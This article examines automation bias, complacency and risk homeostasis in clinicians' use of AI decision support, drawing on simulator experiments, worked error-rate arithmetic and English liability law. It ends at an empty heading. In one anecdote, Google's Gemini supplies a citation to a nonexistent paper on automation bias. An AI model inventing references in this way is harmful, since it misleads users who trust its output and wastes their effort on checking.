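# Automation bias and risk homeostasis in clinicians' use of AI decision support

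## What are automation bias and risk homeostasis, and why are they discussed together in medicine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Risk homeostasis is the theory that people who feel safer take less care, until their risk returns to a level they accept. Automation bias comes from aviation research and risk homeostasis from the study of road traffic. Some writers on medical AI now use them together to explain how a doctor with good software can still make a bad decision.

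Suppose an emergency doctor sees a man with pneumonia and a history of asthma. She thinks he is sicker than he looks and plans to admit him, but the hospital's software, which estimates a pneumonia patient's chance of dying, rates him as low-risk. She doubts herself and sends him home with antibiotics. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) describes a real algorithm that systematically classed pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals routinely sent such patients to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances, so asthma looked harmless in the survival figures.

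Software of this kind is called clinical decision support, a term for any program that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as an alert, a risk score, a marked image or a suggested diagnosis. The doctor made a commission error, meaning that she followed wrong advice. Suppose instead that the software shows no scores and only puts a red flag beside the names of patients in danger. No flag appears beside this man's name, so she never asks whether he needs a bed. That is an omission error, a failure to notice or act on something because the system did not flag it. The distinction is less clear for reassuring results, because "low risk" is advice but, like a missing flag, it can lead the doctor to stop looking. Reassuring results may also be the most dangerous, since Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) note in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that automation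 bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

Definitions of automation bias differ. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the term to aviation, and the usual wording comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes their description of people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review with a focus on healthcare, define it more loosely as "the tendency to over-rely on automation". The looser definition can be applied only if somebody knows how much reliance would have been right. Mosier's is hard to apply because it describes a mental process that nobody can observe directly.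 A commission error doesn't prove that a doctor took a shortcut, because the doctor may have gone back to the X-ray and the blood tests, thought hard, and still agreed with a wrong score.

Automation complacency, a closely related problem, is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been reliable. In the pneumonia case, it would have developed earlier, over the months when the doctor stopped comparing the scores with her own estimates because they nearly always matched. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on automation bias and complacency and concludes that they are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention plays a central role in both.

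Clinicians should aim for appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, rather than simply trusting the software less. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* cites the psychologist John Lee and his colleagues for the point that appropriate reliance depends on understanding what a system can and cannot do. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* pairs automation bias with algorithmic aversion, the undue rejection of good advice. A doctor who ignored every score would never make a commission error, but she would also miss every chance to use a score to catch her own mistakes.

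### Weighing advice and taking care

Risk compensation means taking less care when one feels better protected, which may cancel some of the protection. Risk homeostasis, psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory, is the stronger claim that people keep adjusting their behavior until the risk returns to the level they accept. Both concern how much care a person takes when a task feels safe, while automation bias is about how a person weighs a piece of advice.

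Automation bias begins when the low-risk score appears or an expected flag fails to appear, but risk compensation could begin before the doctor uses the software. Knowing that the software will check her work, she asks the man fewer questions and listens to his chest for less time. She might do this even if the software's advice were perfectly correct, or if the safeguard were something other than a computer, such as a senior colleague who reviews every discharge.

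Complacency is harder to distinguish from risk compensation because in both cases the person appears to have stopped checking, but the causes differ. Risk compensation occurs only when a doctor feels safer and changes her behavior as a result. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, so a doctor with six other patients can monitor the software badly without feeling any safer.

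### How the two ideas came together

Automation bias and risk homeostasis have been discussed together for only a short time. In June 2017, Cosima Gretton published the article *The Dangers of AI in Health Care: Risk Homeostasis and Automation Bias* on the website Towards Data Science.

Two years later Challen and colleagues discussed automation bias and complacency at more length in a *BMJ Quality & Safety* survey of what could go wrong with machine learning in medicine. They describe clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, "perhaps transferring responsibility for decision-making onto the machine". In their example, a usually reliable system is used on a patient unlike those in its training data. Instead of failing safely, it confidently predicts a low risk of malignancy, and a busy clinician does not question the result. They do not mention risk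 homeostasis. They expect people to miss errors when a system has been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift, and none of these conditions concerns how much risk a person is willing to bear. *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence in patient care* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2019) likewise places automation bias among the cognitive challenges of working with AI.

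In *Artificial Intelligence Risks*, from the American malpractice insurer MedPro, Cascella takes the description of automation bias from Challen and colleagues and adds, citing Gretton, that it "might occur as a result of risk homeostasis". Cascella argues that if AI seems accurate or even infallible, clinicians may be more likely to accept wrong recommendations, or to do nothing unless the system prompts them.

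This is a hypothesis, and Cascella rightly hedges it with "might". The article reports no experiment that changed how safe clinicians felt and then measured how they handled advice. Its definition of risk homeostasis is also weaker than the term implies. Cascella describes people adjusting their behaviour to the risk they perceive, taking more care when an activity seems less safe, which is risk compensation. Risk homeostasis adds the claim that people return to an accepted level of risk, which Cascella's argument neither includes nor requires.

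In a version of the article from 2025 or later, Cascella keeps the claim and cites as an example a study of endoscopists who became worse at spotting polyps after getting used to an AI system for finding them. The study's title calls this deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A doctor who has lost skill may be trying as hard as ever, so the example supports neither risk homeostasis nor its supposed link to automation bias.

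In a newsletter post on generative AI in healthcare, rdbruce makes a similar connection, calling automation bias an example of the Peltzman effect. The effect is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who proposed that people offset safety measures by changing their behaviour. On this view, a physician who treats the AI's work as a safety measure feels tempted to skip the critical review. The post offers no data either, but it describes how Google's Gemini supplied a reference to a paper on automation bias that did not exist. When rdbruce couldn't find the paper in two databases, he or she assumed that the searches were at fault and looked again on the journal's own site. Giving Gemini's answer too much weight against the search results is a good example of automation bias, but the anecdote fits the Peltzman effect poorly because rdbruce checked more, not less.

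Still, the pairing is easy to understand. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports earlier researchers' suggestion that people mentally hand over a task, and responsibility for it, to an automated system, which can make them less vigilant than they would be working alone. A clinician who did this would probably both check less and give the output too much weight, and an observer would see a single careless decision.

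### How researchers measure automation bias

Clinicians also make wrong decisions without software, so a count of the wrong decisions they make with it is weak evidence of automation bias. Researchers can address this by including a control condition in which the software gives no advice. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian students in the last two years of a medical degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients on a simulated system. Every scenario included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. The system gave correct alerts in some scenarios. In others it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alarm about a safe one, and in the control scenarios it did no checking. This is a planted-error experiment, in which researchers insert wrong advice at a known rate and measure how participants respond.

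The students missed the unsafe medicine in 77.8% of scenarios with the faulty system and 49.1% in the control condition, so the faulty support increased these errors by 28.7 percentage points. The baseline was much lower for commission errors. Students left out the safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios with a false alarm, compared with 7.4% without decision support.

Another method is to compare each person's answers before and after the advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* does this, defining automation bias as changing to a less correct answer because of the computer. It also examines changes for the better. Accuracy generally fell when participants saw a heatmap, an overlay marking the areas of the image behind the software's prediction, and rose again when they saw the software's yes-or-no diagnosis and percentage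 confidence.

Before-and-after results can produce two very different numbers from the same behaviour. Suppose that a clinician works through 100 cases and the advice is wrong in 20 of them. She had 14 of those 20 right at first, and after seeing the advice she changes 5 of the 14 to the wrong answer. Her switching rate is 5 of 14, or 36%. Yet the advice has spoiled only 5 of 100 cases, or 5%. The two are connected by a simple product:

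share of all cases spoiled = share with wrong advice × share of those first right × switching rate

Here that is 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.36, or about 0.05.

Both figures are needed. The switching rate measures how often the clinician abandons a right answer when the software gives a wrong one, but not how often she receives wrong advice. The 5% is the share of all her cases that are spoiled in this way, so it depends on both her behaviour and the quality of the software. If the system were wrong in only 2 cases out of 100 and nothing else changed, that share would drop to about 0.5%, although she would be just as suggestible.

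In reality, the rest would probably change too. If people catch the fewest errors in systems that are generally reliable, as Challen and colleagues argue, her switching rate should rise as wrong advice becomes rarer, and one in 200 would be too hopeful. This is a good reason not to apply numbers from an experiment directly to a ward. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives a similar warning about a well-known mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which a simulated system gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 test cases.

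Reports often say how often clinicians switched to a system's wrong answer without saying how often the system was wrong. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a computerised diagnostic system in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for the system's wrong one in 6% of cases. That would be 60% of the cases in which the system was wrong if it was wrong in 10% of all cases, but only 12% if it was wrong in half of them.

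Even together, the two figures leave out some effects of the advice. In 6 of the 20 cases with wrong advice, the clinician was wrong from the start, so the switching rate doesn't count them. If the question was yes or no, the software agreed with her mistake and may have stopped her from taking a second look that would have corrected it. Suppose she was also wrong at first in 16 of the other 80 cases, and the advice led her to correct 9 of them. She would then finish 4 cases better off overall, even with automation bias. Goddard and colleagues observed the same mixture in the research, where decision support mostly improves performance but the new errors it introduces often go unrecognised.

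Both figures would reflect almost none of the effect of risk compensation, because they take the clinician's first answer as the baseline. If she looked less carefully the first time because she knew that advice was coming, she might have got 14 of the 20 right instead of the 17 she would have got working alone. Neither the 36% nor the 5% would include those 3 additional errors. To detect them, researchers would have to compare her first answers with those she gives when she expects no help, or record how long she looked and what she checked.

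## Why do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Researchers have proposed four main reasons. People may use the advice as a shortcut, turn their attention to other tasks, get too little practice at catching rare errors, or look at contrary evidence without taking it in. Much of the evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, where researchers can count every failure people miss and log every reading they open.

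### Advice as a shortcut

Checking takes effort, and a finished answer on a screen lets people avoid it. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) write in *Black Box Warning* that people naturally take "the cognitive path of least resistance". To test a low-risk score against her own judgement, the doctor with the pneumonia patient would have to go back over his breathing, blood tests and history. If the score usually matches her conclusion, that work will usually seem wasted.

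Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, studied this in pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. The pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for omission and commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes similar trials on a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays that closely resembled those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers had programmed the crew-alert system to signal an engine fire.

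*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Mosier, describes an experiment with a control group. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka had told the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

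Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and 23.1% followed all six. The students had ten minutes' practice and were not responsible for passengers, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of pilots or doctors. The difference between the groups is more useful, because both faced the same six unannounced events.

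In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka told some of them that they must verify every instruction. They still followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for students told only that they could verify, a difference small enough to be chance. Explaining omission and commission errors to students lowered that average to 2.59 but did not reduce omissions. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction made a measurable difference. The students' errors therefore can't have come only from not knowing they should check.

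If people use advice as a shortcut, more complete advice should be more tempting, but the evidence is mixed. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid only identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially when the aid made recommendations, and they often followed it even when it contradicted what they could feel in the aircraft's movements. Manzey and colleagues also compared three aids of their own, from one that only diagnosed a fault to one that also carried out the repair, but found no significant difference in how often people accepted a wrong diagnosis.

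### Attention that goes elsewhere

Whether people keep checking also depends on what else they have to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

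After about 20 minutes, people using the routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people using the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. This suggests that trust built by a steady record is not the whole explanation, because that trust should have developed whether or not people also had to manage fuel.

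Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both arise because people have limited attention and tend to withdraw it from whatever seems to be working well. If the system is a monitor, the result is complacency, because nobody is watching when it fails. If the system gives advice, people don't check the advice and so make the errors of automation bias. Each uneventful hour then makes the neglect seem harmless. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) apply this account to clinicians. They describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" and argue that experts are no better protected from it than amateurs, but they report no new data.

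Attention can also drift when a person has nothing else to do. Casner, who studied pilots supervising automation, told Inside Science that when a flight goes to plan, pilots fall into a lull, "thinking about other things, staring at a piece of automation that's doing just fine". A half-hour laboratory session may be too short to produce that kind of boredom.

### Looking without taking in

Manzey and colleagues tested whether people who accept wrong advice have looked at the evidence against it. They used a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. Whenever a fault occurred, the operator had to identify its cause and order the right repair. Each reading appeared only when the operator clicked on it, and only for ten seconds, so the researchers had a record of which readings the operator had opened.

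Their first experiment had 56 engineering students, of whom 42 used an aid that diagnosed faults and 14 worked without one. The researchers trained all of them, tested their knowledge of the faults, and warned those with the aid to check its diagnoses. The aid was right every time until late in the experiment, when it misdiagnosed a fault that 13 of the 14 unaided students identified correctly. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

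The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent their usual time. The first group probably slowed down because they had noticed the contradiction, which suggests that the others had not noticed it. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

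In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had just looked at. Of the 11 who had accepted it, six hadn't opened all the necessary readings, and four of the other five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Only one seems to have noticed that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

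Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it. The numbers are small, but they are a reason for people who investigate medical errors to be careful with computer logs. An investigator can tell from a log that a doctor opened the blood results before she agreed with a risk score, but not whether she took them in.

### Why a better system's errors can be harder to catch

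A clinician who uses a system on 20 patients a day meets an error about once a day if 5% of its advice is wrong, but only about once every ten working days if 0.5% is wrong. With the more accurate system, she may never learn that an error occurred unless somebody tells her how the patient fared. Even if she does find out, errors are so rare that she gets little practice in recognising them. She may not even have seen the system fail, since the chance of getting through her first 50 patients without an error is about 78%, compared with 8% for the less accurate system.

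A single failure can change how people treat a system. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students accepted it, compared with 20.4% of those who had never seen it fail. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure also opened more of the necessary readings in between, 97.4% compared with 92.0%.

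A longer run of correct diagnoses, however, had no significant effect. Students who had just seen 20 in a row were about as likely to accept the wrong one as students who had seen five. The 1993 experiment doesn't show that accuracy itself makes people careless either, because Parasuraman and colleagues compared constant reliability with variable reliability, and some of the constant routines had low reliability. These experiments support the narrower claim that people check better when they have seen the system fail or its performance vary. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, which draws on interviews and published research, warns that clinicians may grow less critical of a system in successful routine use, particularly if failures are rare or go unreported. If the narrower claim is right, each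 unreported failure is a missed chance for a hospital to show its staff what the system gets wrong.

A better system's errors might be hard to catch for two other reasons. Casner argues that more capable automation pushes pilots further from the task, so when it can't handle a situation, they may not fully understand what it was doing. Developers also presumably fix the obvious errors first, which would leave errors that are more likely to look plausible.

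The better system may still be safer overall, even if clinicians check it less. In 10,000 cases, a system that is wrong 5% of the time makes 500 errors. If clinicians accepted 4.5% of them, as the more wary students did, about 23 would get through. A system that is wrong 0.5% of the time makes only 50 errors, and about 10 would get through even if clinicians accepted 20.4% of them. For the better system to let through more errors, its users would have to accept over 45% of its wrong answers. That rate is high but conceivable, since the rate in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues was 43%.

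### Workload, difficulty and self-confidence

Among the conditions thought to reduce checking, workload has clear experimental support, because participants in the 1993 study monitored well when they had no other tasks. People also check less when verification is harder. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to be sure. Students with the most automated aid cut back most on these hardest checks, usually by looking at the readings but skipping the interventions. A busy doctor might similarly glance at the notes but not repeat an examination.

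The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. Manzey and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the most automated aid waited for a fixed interval and then acted unless the operator vetoed it. Operators using this aid gained nothing by agreeing quickly, and they spent more time checking than operators with a less automated aid. This is consistent with time pressure discouraging checking, but Manzey and colleagues caution that strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret.

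Health Education England expects less experienced clinicians to rely more on AI, while Janhonen and colleagues argue that expertise does not protect against automation bias. Both could be right. Experts know more that might contradict the AI's advice, but this knowledge won't help if they aren't paying attention.

Lack of self-confidence works differently, because a person can notice that they disagree with the computer and still defer to it. Health Education England lists under-confidence as a possible cause of automation bias, for instance among non-specialists. Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he has fallen behind, rather than that the computer is wrong. The doctor who sent her pneumonia patient home thought he looked ill but then doubted herself. Only one of the 11 students Manzey and colleagues questioned seems to have done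 the same, but the readings in their simulation clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis. Medical evidence is often less clear, so self-doubt probably causes a larger share of commission errors in hospitals.

### Is it reasonable not to check?

Relying on an aid without checking every answer can be sensible. Skitka's students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events with the aid, compared with 83.68 without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. If those rates held, the aid would have improved overall performance as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. Clinicians can't check everything, and trying to would leave them less time for patients who needed it more.

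A simple rule captures this argument. A check is worth making if

e × d × H > c

where e is the system's error rate, d is the chance that the check catches an error, H is the harm avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of checking. H and c can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one.

Suppose d is 0.8, H is 500 and c is 5. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = 8, which is more than c. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, a check is worth only 2, which is less than c. The two are equal at an error rate of 1.25%. On this view, a clinician who stops checking once the error rate falls below 1.25% isn't biased or lazy.

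Some of the findings fit the rule. Students checked less when checks were harder, which raises c, and more after they had seen a failure, which raises their estimate of e. As students in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues gained experience, they sensibly saved effort by no longer opening some readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening over 90% of the essential ones.

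Other findings fit the rule badly. Skitka's students believed that about 18% of the aid's instructions were wrong, when the true figure was 6%. They could check an instruction by glancing at another part of the screen, yet they followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. A tiny H could explain this, since a mistake in a laboratory does a student almost no harm. It doesn't explain the 16 students who opened all the evidence and still accepted a wrong diagnosis, because someone who had decided that checking wasn't worthwhile wouldn't have opened the evidence.

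In terms of the rule, these students had let d fall close to zero. A low d can also lead clinicians to stop checking altogether. If a clinician checks carelessly and catches only 30% of errors, then at an error rate of 2% each check is worth 3 but takes 5 to make. She could reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of time and stop, when it would be better to check carefully.

Even a clinician who follows the rule may check too little, because she bears the burden of checking when most of the harm from an error falls on the patient. Suppose she feels only a tenth of the harm, through distress or fear of a complaint. For her, H is then 50, and at an error rate of 2%, a check with a burden of 5 has an expected benefit to her of only 0.8. Checking becomes worthwhile for her only when the error rate exceeds 12.5%, ten times the break-even rate when all the harm counts. Many clinicians surely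 care more than this, and some of the burden of checking falls on other patients who have to wait. But a clinician will check less if she feels less of the harm, which may happen if she thinks the software shares the responsibility.

The rule also gives bad results if e is an average, because a system's error rate differs between patients. Suppose a system is wrong about five of 1,000 patients, an average of 0.5%. Suppose also that 50 of the patients are unlike those in the system's training data, and that three of the five errors are among them. The error rate for these 50 is 6%, so a check is worth 24, nearly five times the effort it takes. For the other 950, a check is worth less than 1. A clinician who uses the average will check nobody, although she should check the 50. A man with both pneumonia and asthma may well be one of them, but she can recognise this only if she considers his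 history before accepting the score, which is part of the check she has decided to skip.

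## Does relying on a system reduce a clinician's responsibility?

A clinician who relies on a system may feel less responsible for the result, but in English law she is probably just as liable for it. Her own sense of responsibility, other people's judgment of it and her legal liability are separate matters. If the doctor who sent her pneumonia patient home felt that the software had made the decision, she had less reason to recheck his history, but his family could still sue over her decision.

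In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which deals mainly with military systems, Cummings argues that accountability could erode if computers weaken their users' sense of moral agency and responsibility. In medicine, clinicians may also regain that sense of responsibility too late to help the patient. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that clinicians often feel responsible after a patient comes to harm, even when the organisation is at fault, and that some develop depression or post-traumatic stress disorder.

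Other people seem to blame the clinician too. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on mock consultations in which British hospital doctors used a simulated AI tool to advise actors playing patients. The doctors were deciding whether to start insulin or recommend a caesarean section. Clinicians and patient representatives widely agreed that the clinician would be liable if things went wrong. When asked who would be liable, several doctors answered just "Me". A member of the project's public panel said that people are always "looking to blame a person in the end, not a thing".

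The white paper contrasts this with an Alan Turing Institute survey in which only 30% of clinicians clearly understood who was responsible for a wrong decision made using AI. The doctors in the mock consultations had just made a decision themselves, so the answer may have seemed more obvious to them.

### Sharing the work

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to feel less responsible for a task when others share it. It is one explanation for social loafing, which is putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a study of 140 people in 32 brainstorming teams, in which diffusion of responsibility helped explain the effect of team size on loafing. Skitka cites an older experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

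Skitka also asked the students who had flown simulated flights with an automated aid whether it had let them "off-load responsibility" for their tasks. Those who agreed more strongly made more omission and commission errors. But the students answered after the flights, and those who thought the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, so both answers may just reflect how much a student had relied on the aid.

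Loafing matters most where a second pair of eyes is supposed to be the safeguard. If two people each catch 70% of problems and work independently, together they should catch 91%, as Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates. More generally, if one catches a share *a* of the problems and the other a share *b*:

share caught by the pair = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

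Suppose a doctor working alone catches 80% of problems and software catches 60%. Together they should catch 92%. If she loafs and catches only 70%, the pair still catches 88%. Her own rate would have to fall below 50% before patients were worse off than when she worked alone and caught 80%. This calculation assumes that she and the software don't tend to miss the same problems, and it ignores cases in which she abandons a correct finding because the software disagrees. Even so, it shows that loafing can waste much of the benefit of a second check without making the check harmful.

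However, the benefit of a second person can disappear if both people make less effort. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring (2018)*, participants monitored an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who expected only the team's performance to be evaluated made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. The two partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

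Loafing seems to depend on what the second person knows about the first one's work. Cymek describes earlier experiments in which pairs of people checked the quality of chemicals, one after the other, alongside other tasks. The second person checked much less when they could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner, but neither partner loafed when the ratings were hidden. People who cut back on the shared task didn't put more effort into their individual task, so competition for attention doesn't fully explain the loafing.

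In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the human partner with a robot arm and asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for defects. Students in the team condition saw red marks presented as the robot's findings, though the robot did not actually inspect the boards. The marks were right for the first 240 images. Five defects in the last 80 images had no mark, and students working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of them, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

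The two groups spent about as long on each image and uncovered about as much of it. They also reported feeling similarly responsible, so the robot seems to have reduced what students noticed without reducing their sense of responsibility. A hospital that asked its staff whether they still felt responsible could therefore miss the problem. But the experiment may not have measured loafing. People often miss things that they rarely find, and students with the robot had gone through 240 images without an unmarked defect, while those working alone had been finding them throughout. The difference was also small, and significant only on a one-sided test.

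In Cymek's 2024 experiments, the closest of these to medicine, participants searched for a letter E hidden in images made to resemble mammograms. When partners worked without seeing each other's marks, neither loafed, and pairs found 6.4 of every nine targets, compared with 3.6 for people working alone. In a second experiment, people checking after a supposedly reliable partner could see that partner's marks. They spent less time on each image than the people who went first (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone. When the marks stopped appearing, the people checking second found about as many targets as people working alone (3.1 of nine compared with 3.2).

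None of the participants in these experiments was a clinician at work, so the results are better evidence of when loafing occurs than of how much occurs in hospitals. On a ward, a doctor's name is on the decision, which should discourage loafing. But she usually has other work waiting, and loafing was clearest in experiments where people had several tasks. Cymek cites interview studies in which double-checking medicine doses risked reducing individual responsibility and encouraging deference to authority. Studies of real mammograms read by two radiologists have had mixed results, but they didn't measure effort, so they can't show whether loafing was the reason.

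### Does accountability make people check?

If people check less because they feel less responsible, making them accountable should help, and *Redundant Automation Monitoring* found that it did. Participants who had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance monitored about as well as people working alone, and these pairs did better than individuals.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a simulated combat task, in which 52 undergraduates identified targets with an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students whom the researchers had made accountable. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people many reasons to doubt it, so accountability may help less with a medical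 system that rarely fails.

The result was less encouraging with professionals. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights, it made no significant difference to performance. Pilots are already accountable for their passengers' lives in ordinary work, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. Mosier and colleagues later analysed pilots who already felt accountable for their performance, but this can't show that the feeling changed their behaviour, since more careful pilots may also have felt more accountable.

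The accountability in the partner experiments was also unlike legal liability. Participants knew that somebody would look at their individual results soon after the session. A doctor who agrees with a wrong risk score may never learn that it was wrong, let alone face a claim. Any claim concerns one harmed patient and does not cover the many times she skipped a check without causing harm. Routine feedback on her decisions would be much closer to what worked in the laboratory.

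### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton and colleagues argue that current AI systems leave clinicians with too much liability for the control they have. By analogy with a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine, they use "liability sink" for a person who absorbs the liability for a system's mistakes. They give the example of software that recommends insulin for a patient with diabetes. The clinician may not know that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and its advice makes her doubt her own judgement. Making up her mind first helps only if the software's advice then matches her decision. If it doesn't, she has to choose between advice whose reasoning she can't examine and her own decision, which she now trusts less.

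Their legal argument is about whom an injured patient could sue most easily. In England and Wales, a patient can claim that the clinician was negligent, and the employer is then normally liable for the clinician's mistake under the doctrine of vicarious liability. This gives the patient a defendant who can pay, but the patient must first establish that an individual employee was at fault, so the clinician can still be found negligent even if the hospital pays.

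A claim against the developer is much harder. The patient would have to prove that the software was defective, which could require expensive experts. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product. Where the Act does apply, courts assess whether the product was defective when it was supplied, which excludes later updates. The developer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A clinician who loses a case may ask the developer to contribute to the damages, but she faces the same problems of proof, and the developer's contract may exclude such claims.

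The article is a prediction from legal principles and describes no case in which a court held a clinician liable for following an AI system. Its lead author, Lawton, runs clinical AI at an English hospital trust and declares a competing interest as "a potential liability sink".

Holm and colleagues start from similar law but worry more about the patient. Under the Bolam test in English law, a doctor who was wrong has a defence against negligence if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts and that a court finds logical. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior emergency doctor whose department tells her to use a system that diagnoses chest pain better than the average cardiologist. Rejecting its advice might feel to her like overruling a senior colleague on the phone. They argue that clinicians in her position will predictably rely on the system too much, and that in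 most cases this won't be negligent.

Both accounts could be right, because a claim can be the easiest one to bring and still fail. The clinician is then sued, but the patient gets no compensation. In the pneumonia case, the doctor was probably negligent if any competent emergency doctor would have admitted a man with his history of asthma, whatever the score was. If responsible doctors elsewhere were also sending such patients home based on the score, she would have a defence, and the patient might have nobody else he could realistically sue.

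### Should the person who decides answer for the decision?

There is a good case for holding the clinician responsible. She can examine the patient, ask about his history and reject the software's advice, while the software has only the information somebody has entered. If she could blame the software whenever it was wrong, she would have less reason to use these advantages. Several doctors in the mock consultations took this view. One said that "you can't blame a tool for the decision you make", and another compared the AI's advice to national guidelines, which a doctor is also free to reject.

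Not understanding how the software works isn't enough to excuse a clinician from responsibility. Lawton and colleagues acknowledge that doctors already use automated readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs) without being able to see easily how the software produces them. To use an instrument responsibly, doctors need to know when it is likely to be wrong, but they don't need to be able to explain every calculation.

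The disagreement is about how much the clinician could have done in each case. The pneumonia doctor thought her patient looked ill and knew he had asthma, so she had reasons not to follow the score, and it seems fair to hold her responsible for ignoring them. The clinician with the diabetes software had no such reasons if nobody had told her it was less accurate for patients like hers. Holding her solely responsible wouldn't have prevented the error, and it would have excused the people who could have warned her.

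In their white paper, Lawton and colleagues propose "clinician responsibility plus", under which the clinician would remain liable but share liability with those who design, produce and deploy the system. A developer who corrects a fault protects every later patient, not just those of one vigilant clinician. Lawton and colleagues note that the European Union has reformed its product liability rules to deal with some of the problems with AI, but that the reforms don't apply in the United Kingdom after Brexit. Until British law changes, they want hospitals to use only tools that supply information and to avoid those that recommend a treatment.

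### Which choice is safer for the clinician?

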